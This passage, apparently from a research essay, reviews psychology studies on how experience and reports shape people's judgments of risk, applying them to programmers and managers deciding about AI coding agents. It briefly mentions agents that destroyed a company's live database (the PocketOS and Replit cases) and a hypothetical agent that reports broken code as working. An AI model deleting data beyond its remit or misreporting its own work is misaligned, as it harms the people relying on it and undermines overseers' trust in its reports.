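Immediately after the late warning, about 80% of the gap between the two groups came from habit, as people repeated what they had been doing. This effect wore off quickly and explained only 10% to 30% of the gap across the last 50 choices. The rest was a lasting difference in how willing the groups were to take the risk.

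An early warning also seems to help only if people have a decision to make when they get it. In a fourth experiment, 60 people watched the outcomes of both buttons for 50 rounds before they started choosing. The timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even the people warned early chose the risky button 77% of the time. If this holds for AI, a safety briefing given weeks before a programmer first uses an agent may have less effect than one given when the programmer is setting the agent's permissions.

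The experiments show that the order of warning and experience matters, but not which group had the right amount of caution. The risky button paid more on average, about 11.5 cents against 10, so the group warned late did better by that standard. For another standard, Barron and colleagues gave 50 people the full odds. Only 28% of those who had to pick one button for 100 plays picked the risky one, and those who could divide the plays between the buttons gave it 24%. The researchers concluded that early warnings bring people closer to the risks they would choose with full information. But these 50 people chose from stated odds, and prospect theory predicts that people who do so give a 1-in-1,000 loss too much weight.

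Barron and colleagues found a similar pattern in the use of cisapride, a stomach drug that about 5 million Americans were taking by 1995. That year, US regulators added their strongest warning to its label. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, however, so repeat users may have needed the drug more or had good reason to think they tolerated it.

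Experienced users may also miss a late warning. Conzola writes in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* that one of the most consistent findings about warnings is that people who are familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey them. This familiarity is partly a feeling, since people's ratings of their familiarity with a product do not correlate highly with how much they have used it.

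### Descriptions shown beside feedback

A warning can stay on the screen while people work, as a notice in an agent's interface might. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) concluded in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description* that people who see the outcomes of their choices neglect descriptions that stay in view, whether simple or complex.

*The description-experience gap and its relation to instructional control* (Viúdez, Keating and Arantes, 2017) describes how that experiment worked and reports a repeat of it with 104 students in Portugal. In both problems, students could take 3 points for certain. The alternative was an 80% chance of 4 points in one problem and a 5% chance of 64 in the other. Some students read the odds and chose once, and the computer played their choice 100 times. Others chose 100 times between unlabelled buttons and saw the outcomes. A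 third group did the same with the odds on display.

In both problems, the mixed group's choices differed significantly from those of students who had only read the odds, but not from those of students who had only seen outcomes. Viúdez and colleagues suspected that the odds were too hard to understand, so they gave another mixed group the expected number of wins and the average payoff as well. This made no difference in the first problem, and the results of the second were inconclusive because the groups' choices were too similar. With about 20 students per group, the study could have missed moderate effects.

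These results don't prove that people ignored the odds. In *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the descriptions and the outcomes contained the same information, so someone who used both could make the same choices as someone who used only the outcomes. The researchers therefore put false labels on the buttons.

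In the first experiment, 172 Americans recruited online repeatedly chose between 2 points for certain and a risky button with a chance of 5 points. A label showed the risky button's chance of success, but it was sometimes false. When the true chance was 80%, participants chose the risky button in 94% of the last 20 rounds if the label was correct, but in only 80% if the label showed 20%. When the true chance was 20%, they chose it in 21% of those rounds if the label was correct and in 31% if it showed 80%. False labels still had some effect after 80 rounds of contrary evidence.

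Conflicting information could also have moved these figures towards 50% by confusing people into choosing more randomly. In another experiment, the risky button gave 6 points 40% of the time. A false label of 80% raised risky choices from 60% to 75% in the last 20 rounds. Confusion can't easily explain this move away from 50%. But when the button gave 6 points 80% of the time, making it a much better choice, a false label of 40% had no effect by the end.

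Weiss-Cohen and colleagues then varied how far the label was from the truth. Another 240 people chose between 2 points for certain and a 50% chance of 4.

| Chance of winning on the label | Risky choices in the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| No label | 50% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% (correct) | 48% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 52% |

The labels of 1% and 99% changed choices less than the more believable labels of 25% and 75%, although the difference between 75% and 99% was only marginally significant. But people's estimates of how often they had won kept rising with the number on the label, even at the extremes. A report may therefore change what people think happened more than it changes what they do.

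In the mathematical model that best fitted all these choices, people gave the label full weight at first and 15% to 30% of that weight after many rounds, depending on how believable the label was. The instructions probably lowered these figures, because participants were told that the frequency of winning might differ from the label and that they should judge each button by the rewards it gave. Shlomi (2014), in *Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description*, found a similar discount when people combined descriptions with experience to judge probabilities.

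The false labels are also easier to check against experience than a warning about a rare failure is. Winning five times in ten tries is about ten million times less likely if the chance of winning is 1% than if it is 50%. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks will usually complete 50 without a failure. A programmer who dismisses a warning after 50 safe tasks may be treating it like a false label, even though the warning and the experience don't conflict.

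Descriptions have more effect when they help people see something they would learn only slowly from outcomes. Viúdez, Keating and colleagues (*Instructional control in choice tasks*, 2022) had 47 students in Mexico choose between chances of winning one point, such as 40% and 20%. When one option was clearly better, students who also saw the odds chose it more often than those who learned only from outcomes, but the evidence was weak because significance depended on one-tailed tests. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (*Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, 2018) found that descriptions helped most in moderately complex tasks. In simple tasks people learned quickly without them, and in very complex tasks the descriptions were hard to use.

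One person may also have the experience while another has only a description, as with the programmer and the manager. *When Experience Meets Description* (2017) reports experiments with pairs in which one member had learned about a gamble from a description and the other from experience. The two compromised to reach a joint decision, which reduced the biases of both. A company might get a similar benefit if the programmer and the manager set the agent's permissions together, provided that neither can overrule the other.

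### Personal risk, societal risk and the source of information

None of these experiments asked people to judge a risk to society, and reports might have more influence on such judgments. Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed this in 1984 as part of the impersonal impact hypothesis, which also holds that direct experience mainly affects how people judge their own risk.

Direct experience does not always change how people protect themselves. In the research Simonsohn and colleagues review, people who had been in car accidents were no more likely to wear seat belts, and the results for crime victims were mixed. People who had lived through a natural disaster prepared more for the next one. Most of these studies measured behaviour rather than perceived risk, often by asking people what they did, and they did not record what people had heard from others. They therefore cannot show whether experience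 matters more than reports.

Even if reports mainly affect judgments about society, they can also affect personal decisions. The early warnings in Barron and colleagues' experiments changed how people risked their own money, and fewer people started taking cisapride after the warning. But both warnings concerned a choice the reader was about to make, while a news story is usually about somebody else. A notice that the programmer's own access token can delete the live database may therefore affect their sense of personal risk more than the PocketOS story does, even though the danger is the same.

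### The case for giving experience more weight

Giving more weight to experience can be reasonable. People should weigh evidence by how much they can learn from it about the decision they face, and they may learn less from a report than from their own outcomes. A user who cannot check a report may therefore be right to discount it, though how strongly this justifies discounting it depends on what is wrong with the report.

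The report may be biased or exaggerated. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues mention road signs that warn of ice in places where ice is rare, and drivers who learn to ignore them are responding to a real fault in the signs. Warnings have also become much more common. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser note in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* that a US law of 1927 required them for a dozen of the most toxic chemicals, whereas people now see them on cigarettes, near falling rocks and in drug advertisements. With AI, the developer may have a reason to understate a failure, and a competitor or a news outlet may have a reason to exaggerate it. But users should discount a report only in the direction of its source's bias. If a company admits to a failure it had reason to hide, they should take the admission more seriously.

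A report may also be vague. The PocketOS story gives no failure rate, so the programmer cannot use it to work out how many checks are worthwhile. But if they had not known that an agent could do such damage, the story should still change their mind about what is possible.

A report may also disagree with someone's experience because it describes different circumstances. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues cite a British hospital where the doctors' experience of deaths differed from the risks calculated from American research. A programmer may likewise work on a different kind of code, with a newer model and tighter permissions than PocketOS had. Such differences are often the best reason to give a report less weight, but it is easy to misuse them. Barron and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who have had unprotected sex without a pregnancy may conclude too readily that they are infertile.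 A programmer whose agent has never deleted anything may similarly credit their careful instructions when they have just been lucky.

Finally, the report may be out of date, since people learn continuously from their own outcomes while written descriptions take time to revise. But experience also goes out of date, and six months with one version of an agent may teach a user little about a new version that can carry out longer tasks and use more tools.

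These reasons cannot explain everything in the experiments. Simonsohn and colleagues' students gave their own group double weight even though all the information was equally reliable, precise, relevant and recent. They may have been applying a habit that works well elsewhere but would cost them money here. Distrust of the warning doesn't easily explain Barron and colleagues' results either, because both groups got the same warning from the same experimenters. At most, people warned halfway through might have wondered why nobody had told them earlier.

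### When a reasonable discount becomes an error

A short calculation shows how much safe experience should count against a warning. Suppose the programmer reads that an agent destroys important data once in every 1,000 tasks, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is right. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there is no risk if the source is wrong. Before considering any experience, the programmer should put the risk at 0.6 in 1,000, which discounts the warning to account for the source's unreliability.

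Each safe task is slightly more likely if the warning is wrong, so it should lower the programmer's confidence in the warning. If that confidence starts at *r*, the reported failure rate is *p*, and *n* independent tasks have gone well, Bayes' theorem gives the new confidence as

*r*(1 − *p*)^*n* / [*r*(1 − *p*)^*n* + (1 − *r*)]

The next table applies this formula to three reported failure rates, starting from 60% each time.

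| Reported failure rate | Confidence after 50 safe tasks | Confidence after 2,500 safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 59% |

After six months and 2,500 safe tasks, the programmer can rightly dismiss a claim that the agent fails once in 100 tasks and has good reason to doubt a rate of one in 1,000, but has almost no evidence about a rate of one in 100,000. The programmer would need about 2,600 safe tasks before confidence in the one-in-1,000 warning fell to 10%, so dismissing that warning after 50 tasks is an error.

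The programmer can also mistakenly count the same experience twice. They might decide that the source is unreliable because nothing bad has happened, and then cite the lack of failures as separate evidence that the agent is safe, even though the formula already includes those safe tasks.

Sometimes the tasks should not count as evidence. If the warning is about agents that can reach a live database, and the programmer's agent has only worked on a test copy without that access, 2,500 safe tasks are equally likely whether the warning is right or wrong, so confidence should stay at 60%.

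A source that exaggerates may still be describing a real danger. Suppose that if the reported failure rate of one in 1,000 is wrong, the true rate is one in 10,000 rather than zero. After 2,500 safe tasks, the programmer should then expect a failure about once in 4,500 tasks, compared with once in 9,100 if a wrong report meant no risk at all.

Someone who is right to trust a warning less may still be wrong to drop a precaution. Suppose a deletion would cost $1 million, and checking the agent's commands costs $2 per task and always prevents deletions. If the warning is right and the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, the expected loss without checks is $10 per task, so checking is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 20% chance of being right. After 2,500 safe tasks, the programmer still gives it a 59% chance, so checking remains worthwhile despite their safe record and any doubts about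 the source.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

How far to trust experience also depends on where it comes from. In 2015, Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer distinguished the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned. They called a learning environment "kind" if the two settings match, which makes experience a good guide, and "wicked" if they don't match because the outcomes people saw were incomplete, unrepresentative or misleading.

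If a programmer wants to know how often a coding agent's code fails the tests, personal experience is a fairly good guide, because the tests run within minutes, failures are common, and tomorrow's tasks will probably resemble today's. On this question, the programmer should usually trust the results of a few hundred of their own tasks over a general report about coding agents.

Experience is a less reliable guide to the risk of security flaws. The agent may write code that passes every test but lets an attacker in eight months later. By then, the programmer may have changed jobs or may not connect the attack with the agent. Doing more tasks with the agent would make the programmer more confident without making their judgment more accurate, because they don't find out which code was flawed.

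Agents delete databases so rarely that a programmer cannot easily judge the risk from experience, and the programmer's own precautions can make this harder. If they reject every dangerous command, they never find out what would have happened without the check. Their clean record then reflects the agent and the programmer working together, so it is a poor guide to how the agent will perform alone.

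## How memory and feeling turn events into judgments of risk

If a colleague asks the programmer how often coding agents destroy data, the programmer has no failure rates to consult. They have to rely on what they remember, which may include their own sessions, a story from another team and the PocketOS report, or on their general feeling about the agent. Psychologists call the first shortcut the availability heuristic and the second the affect heuristic. Both can draw on reports as well as on use, so using an agent doesn't always influence the judgment more than reading about one.

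### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They may recall a few examples or only sense how easily they could. This shortcut usually works because common things are generally easier to remember than rare ones.

People are good at estimating how much they could recall. Students had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers students actually named.

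People can misjudge how common something is when examples are easy to recall for reasons other than frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

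Another experiment more closely resembles the effect of news. People listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Those who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Of 99 people who instead judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

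The wording of a question also affects which examples people look for. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The relevant figure is the proportion of similar patients who attempted it, but suicidal patients are more memorable, and the clinician may think only of them. A question about deleted databases may lead the programmer to search for deletions and overlook the thousands of tasks in which nothing was deleted.

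Those tasks would be hard to recall one by one anyway. Tversky and Kahneman note that people cannot retrieve separate occurrences when there are many similar ones. People may then rely on a general impression of how often something happened, which can be quite accurate. So the programmer may have a good idea of how often the agent's code fails its tests without remembering many particular failures. But a single news story about a deletion can be easier to recall than any of a hundred uneventful sessions.

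When an event seems unique, people may try to imagine how it could happen, and consider it unlikely if they can't think of a plausible story. Past experience limits these stories. Tversky and Kahneman cite Robert Kates's 1962 study, in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. Memory can make people too confident about AI in the same way, since someone who has seen an AI agent break only small things may not imagine it breaking anything larger.

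### The number of examples or the ease of recalling them

Tversky and Kahneman's account leaves open whether people judge by how many examples they recall or by how easy it feels to recall them. The two usually go together, but Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, separated them by asking people to recall either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Recalling twelve was difficult, and people who did so rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, even though they had recalled more examples of being assertive.

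In another version, the experimenters gave people a different explanation for the difficulty, which was distracting music. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) write that these people based their judgments on the number of examples they recalled, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve. This suggests that the feeling of difficulty caused the original result.

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 results from this literature and found a medium-sized effect, but also signs that journals had published positive results more often than null ones. The feeling of ease explained only part of the effect.

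*Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports a direct replication with 661 people that found no evidence of an effect on assertiveness ratings. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that directly repeated twelve experiments in a large, nationally representative US sample, where only the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate. A meta-analysis can't fully correct for unpublished failures, so these large replications are good reason to doubt the size of the effect, and perhaps whether it exists.

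It is therefore unclear whether someone who struggles to name a fifth AI disaster will conclude that such disasters are rare. Either way, people may judge how common something is from the examples they recall, an idea that has better support in research on risk.

### Causes of death and the news

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. The table shows some of the average estimates by 39 people who knew that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

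| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues identified two biases in people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and in this group the switch came at about 800 deaths a year. They also gave very different estimates for causes that were about equally common. Homicide was about half as common as diabetes, but the average estimate for homicide was four times the estimate for diabetes.

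The researchers suspected that the news partly caused the second bias. They read a local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days spread over a year, and counted 278 reported deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more Americans. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes. Causes with more reported deaths also tended to get estimates that were too high for their actual frequency.

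Knowing about the bias did not help people correct it. The researchers told 30 students that publicity and memorable examples could distort their judgments, and asked them to avoid this. These students did no better than others who got no such advice. In a second attempt, 29 students saw earlier participants' wrong answers and an explanation of the likely causes. They improved 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for a group that got no explanation. If this result applies to AI, telling the manager that newspapers seldom report uneventful sessions may not improve their estimate, because they still wouldn't know how much to correct it.

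### Deaths in one's own circle and deaths in the media

The 1978 study became a standard example of news distorting people's sense of risk, but it did not test statistically whether people overestimated dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the original data and on data from two later studies in Germany and Switzerland. He classified 22 causes as dramatic, such as homicide and tornadoes, and 17 as undramatic, such as diabetes and stroke. He then compared each cause's rank in media coverage and in people's estimates with its rank in the mortality statistics.

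In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes more prominence than their frequency warranted, but people's estimates showed the same pattern only in the American data. Across the three studies together, the evidence favoured no difference in estimates between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one. People still made large errors, but mostly not the ones their newspapers' coverage would have produced.

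Deaths among friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted people's estimates much better than media coverage did. Relying on these deaths may be sensible, because in two of the three studies their number followed the mortality statistics more closely than media coverage did, and in the third the two followed them about equally well. Pachur concluded that people may consider where a remembered example came from and discount those from the news.

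In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) asked people in Germany which of two diseases or causes of death was more common, and compared several explanations of their answers. One was that people recall cases among people they know and choose the risk with more cases. Another was that frequent mentions in print make a risk's name easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign that the risk is common.

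For a mixed set of causes of death, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.67 for recall from people's own circle and 0.43 for media coverage, measured by mentions in print. For infectious diseases, it was 0.40 for recall and −0.25 for media coverage, which means that coverage weakly predicted the opposite pattern. Media coverage was a very good predictor only for types of cancer, where its correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.64 for recall.

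A third explanation, which does not involve availability, did about as well as recall. People may keep a roughly accurate count of the events they meet or hear about, but give estimates too close to the average because their memory is imprecise. This alone would make rare causes seem too common and common ones too rare, as in the 1978 data. The first bias that Lichtenstein and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that people judge risk from a few vivid examples.

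Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, asked 85 students in Basel how many deaths from various causes they could recall from their own circle and how many from news, films and novels. On average, students recalled 0.2 homicides from their own circle and 80 from the media, compared with 0.15 and zero deaths from asthma. Yet their median estimate of annual deaths in Switzerland was 50 for each cause. The actual figures were about 67 for homicide and 145 for asthma, so students underestimated both, especially asthma. Personal examples alone also predicted which of two causes students would think more common better than personal and media examples combined.

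These results are more relevant to a colleague's story about an AI agent than to the programmer's own sessions, because the deaths had happened to other people. They therefore don't directly show that using AI affects judgments of risk more than reports do.

The results also depend on people having cases to recall. The Basel students knew of more deaths from one cause than the other in only 29% of pairs, since they often knew of no deaths from either. Most users will know of no severe AI failures in their own circles, so they will have to judge the risk some other way. They may rely on the media, in which case the findings on mortality would understate its influence, but Pachur and colleagues found more evidence that people turn to their feelings. A model in which students first compared the deaths they knew of, and used their feeling of dread if that didn't settle the matter, best described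 35% of them. A model that added the two together best described another 32%.

The same process could lead the programmer to misjudge AI agents. Suppose that, among their colleagues' projects, they know of two human administrators who deleted live data and no agents that did. Going by these examples, they will think humans are the greater danger. If they also count PocketOS and the Replit case from the news, they will think humans and agents are equally dangerous. But the programmer has worked around human administrators for ten years and agents for six months, and neither count adjusts for this or for how many tasks each group performed.

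### Feeling as a guide to risk

Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic in 2000. They argued that consulting an overall good or bad impression of something can be easier than weighing its pros and cons or recalling many examples. *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak* describes this impression as a summary of all a person's direct and indirect experiences with a hazard. Someone who likes nuclear power, for instance, tends to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and someone who dislikes it tends to do the reverse.

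This link is surprising because risks and benefits often go together in the world. A powerful drug may have large benefits and serious side effects, and an agent that can reach a live database is more useful and more dangerous than one that can't. If people judge risk and benefit from one feeling, evidence of benefit will make them think the risk is lower, even if that evidence contains no information about risk.

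How much feeling matters depends on the question. In Pachur and colleagues' first study, 33 students rated 24 types of cancer on characteristics associated with dread, such as how certain each was to be fatal, and reported how many people they knew who had died of each. When both measures gave a prediction, the number of deaths a student knew of correctly predicted which cancer they would call more common in 74% of pairs, while the dread ratings did so in 54%, barely better than chance. But when students said how much public money the government should spend to prevent one death, the two measures predicted their answers about equally well (60% and 62%).

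In the second study, which used 41 causes of death, recalled deaths predicted 82% of judgments of frequency and a single rating of dread predicted 77%. The two again did about equally well at predicting judgments about spending and students' choices of which cause posed a higher risk of dying. The samples were small and mostly female. The researchers also measured recall and dread without changing either, so the results don't show that feelings caused the answers.

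People answering a survey about AI may look for examples when asked how many companies will lose data to an AI agent next year, but consult their feelings when asked how risky agents are. A difference between users and non-users could therefore appear in answers to only one of the questions.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, varied both recall and feeling to test whether they affect judgments of risk. He had 143 Americans judge 11 causes of death after trying to think of either two or eight people in their circle who had died from the cause. For some judgments, they also saw an unpleasant picture, such as a car crash. When asked to think of eight deaths rather than two, people gave higher estimates of mortality and placed a higher value on saving a life, regardless of their feelings or how much media coverage the cause received.

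The experiment is a stronger test of recall than of feeling. The pictures changed people's feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale, too little to show what a frightening image might do. The test of recall is also limited, because participants could think of no deaths in 63% of judgments. Asking them to recall eight deaths may have raised their estimates partly by suggesting that there were eight to recall. Recalling deaths also seemed to make people feel worse, which in turn seemed to affect their judgments. Memory and feeling may therefore be two steps in one process rather than competing explanations.

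### Dread and unfamiliarity

People fear some unpleasant things much more than others, and a single scale from good to bad cannot explain why. In 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic described two groups of characteristics that help explain the difference, which researchers call dread and unfamiliarity. Pachur and colleagues list characteristics that contribute to dread, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can prevent or control the harm, and whether it kills many people at once or threatens future generations.

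Dread can make a hazard seem very risky even to people who expect it to kill few. Pachur and colleagues cite research from 1979 in which people estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest annual deaths of the hazards they judged, but rated it the riskiest. These answers are consistent, because someone may expect no deaths in a normal year and still worry about a disaster that has a small chance of killing thousands. Someone could likewise expect AI to do little harm next year and still call it one of the greatest risks they face.

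Unfamiliar hazards tend to seem riskier than familiar ones. In 1882, William Simpson, the medical officer of health for Aberdeen, complained that people took measles, whooping cough and scarlet fever too lightly because these diseases were so common, and feared rarer diseases that killed fewer people. *Korean Consumers’ Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information* cites a study in which people more familiar with food hazards rated them as less dangerous, and another in which rescue workers saw less risk in the disasters they knew better. The rescue workers may have been right, however, if they also knew better how to protect themselves from those disasters.

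Using an AI agent should therefore affect some of these characteristics more than others. Programmers who use an agent become familiar with it and gain a sense of control, but they learn almost nothing from routine coding about whether a more capable system could cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. Use may reduce their fear of the agent they work with without changing their dread of advanced AI.

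### Why a statistic may worry people less than a story

Statistics can describe a serious risk and still arouse little feeling. Elke Weber argued in 2006 that this helps explain why many people worried little about climate change. Its worst effects seemed distant and abstract, people learned of them mostly through statistics, and few had suffered serious harm that they attributed to it. On this view, people can accept a scientific estimate and still not feel worried enough to act.

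If Weber is right, people who live through extreme weather should worry more about climate change. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* gives the usual explanation, which is that bad experiences create negative feelings and those feelings raise perceived risk. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who already thinks climate change is dangerous may feel worse about it and be more likely to blame it for a storm. A survey showing that worry and experience occur together is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

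Strong feelings can create the opposite problem. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* describes probability neglect, in which people respond to how good or bad an outcome would be and largely ignore its odds. The paper cites experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which raising the probability of an emotionally charged outcome from 1% to 99% did little to change people's reactions. For the same reason, people might demand a precaution after a disaster without asking how much it reduces the risk.

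A statement that agents destroy data once in 100,000 tasks may not worry readers, especially if it concerns other people's computers. An account of PocketOS's outage may worry them even though it doesn't give the probability of such an outage.

### How a routine might lower perceived risk and a report might raise it

These theories make different predictions for the programmer and the manager. The two cases below apply the theories to AI and are not findings about AI users.

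Suppose the programmer's agent saves an hour a day, responds politely and fixes most of its mistakes when the programmer points them out. After some months, the programmer has come to like it. When the company asks whether the agent should have access to the live database, the programmer relies on this feeling and says the risk is low. The saved hours are good evidence that the agent is useful, and the corrected mistakes are some evidence about its common errors, but neither reveals much about the risk of rare deletions of data.

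Memory would have the same effect if the programmer tried to recall a deletion and couldn't. After reading about PocketOS, though, the programmer would recall one at once. The programmer might then, like Barron and Yechiam's students, estimate the risk as high and keep taking it.

Now suppose the manager reads that an agent wiped out a company's database in nine seconds. That left no time to intervene, and the victims included car-rental businesses that never chose to use the agent. Both details tend to arouse dread. The manager has no pleasant sessions to weigh against the report, so the feeling it leaves may be almost all they have to judge the risk by. They ban agents from every company system, including test copies where a deletion would do no harm.

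The research on causes of death suggests that the report will change some of the manager's answers more than others. It may have only a modest effect on their estimate of how many companies lose data in this way, especially if they know that the press reports the worst cases. It should have a larger effect on how risky agents seem and how much the manager would spend on precautions, because those judgments depend more on feelings. Researchers could test this by asking all three questions before and after people read an incident report.

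The effects could also be reversed. An agent that wastes the programmer's afternoon and still reports that its broken code works would leave them with a bad feeling, which might raise perceived risk even if the agent did no serious harm. A cheerful article about a firm that doubled its output with agents might lower the manager's perceived risk. The affect heuristic predicts that judgments of risk will follow the feeling, whether it came from using AI or from reading about it.

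## What people infer about AI's abilities from using it

Before a company lets a coding agent move its live database to another server, someone has to judge whether the agent can do it. The programmer who uses the agent has seen it fix bugs, write tests and reorganise files, but never move a database. They have to infer this ability from the others, and they can get it wrong even if they remember every session perfectly.

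### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how someone who has seen a language model answer one question revises their belief about whether it will get another right. They call this the human generalization function. People tend to use a model for the questions they think it will get right, so its results in practice depend on their beliefs as well as its abilities.

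A more capable model can therefore produce worse results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Users who work out the first model's limits will ask it only for arithmetic, and every answer will be right. But users who see the second model solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

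The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two widely used tests of language models.

Most people did not change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers switched to mostly using pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. The predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs of questions, so the difference between them is more informative. In one example, a right answer to an easy question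 about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

People can react more to an AI agent's mistakes than to its successes without being biased. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent will complete a task. Under Bayes' theorem, the possible changes in their opinion, weighted by how likely each is, must average to zero. Success is four times as likely as failure, so a failure should lower their opinion four times as much as a success raises it.

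People misjudge what a model can do when two abilities that seem related are not related in the model. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, correctly solved an economics problem about consumer spending but got a short sum wrong. It also kept track of the players in one story about a soccer match but not in another that was almost identical. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

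Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. The score was higher when people were confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they would for someone who uses a model only if they are at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379. The much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

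The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, however, and the expectations were the trained model's predictions of what people would think. Guessing 50% for every question would score 0.5 at either setting. People's expectations were only slightly better than that for GPT-4 at the first setting, and worse for every model at the second. A single answer gave people a poor basis for judging where a model would fail. The study did not test people who had seen hundreds of answers, as the programmer has, and developers have long since replaced the models it used.

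### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

When people know little about a system, they may use what they know about humans, including themselves, as a ready starting point for guesses about it. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites psychological research in which people reason this way about unfamiliar agents, and argues that AI experts are under pressure to do the same.

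Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed and tested the idea that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans, or its success on one that is hard for humans, as strong evidence of its overall ability. In one result that Raux described on the podcast Colloquy, people expected both humans and AI to do worse on problems that humans find harder. They were fairly accurate about humans, but the AI did not do worse as these problems got harder for humans. People therefore overestimated the AI on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

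This kind of inference works well for people because their abilities tend to go together. Suppose an employer thinks a job candidate is equally likely to be a good or a bad bookkeeper. If good bookkeepers get a simple sum wrong 1% of the time and bad ones 30%, one wrong sum should reduce the chance that the candidate is good from 50% to 3%. Now suppose an AI system's mistakes follow a different pattern, so that a good system still gets 10% of simple sums wrong and a bad one 30%. The same mistake should reduce the chance that the system is good only from 50% to 25%. An employer who judges the AI like a human candidate will reject it too readily.

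Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, which Harvard GSAS calls Dewey. Raux said on the podcast that 95% of its answers were helpful. The researchers compared unhelpful answers that were equally uninformative but differed in how closely they resembled what a person might have said. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), the less human-like answers significantly reduced parents' trust in the chatbot and how much they used it. A strange mistake can therefore reduce trust more than an ordinary mistake does, even if neither causes harm. A plausible mistake might reduce trust only slightly even if its consequences are serious, which may be more dangerous.

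People also expect AI to choose as humans do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a user. The average prediction was substantially closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. If the same is true of coding agents, a programmer may assume that an agent would hesitate before deleting a database, as a colleague would.

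People do not always correct these expectations quickly after watching a system fail. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children tried visual puzzles that they found easy but generative AI often got wrong. They expected the AI to solve them, partly because the puzzles were easy and partly because, as one child said, "AI kind of knows everything". Even after they had watched the AI fail repeatedly, its wrong answers still surprised them.

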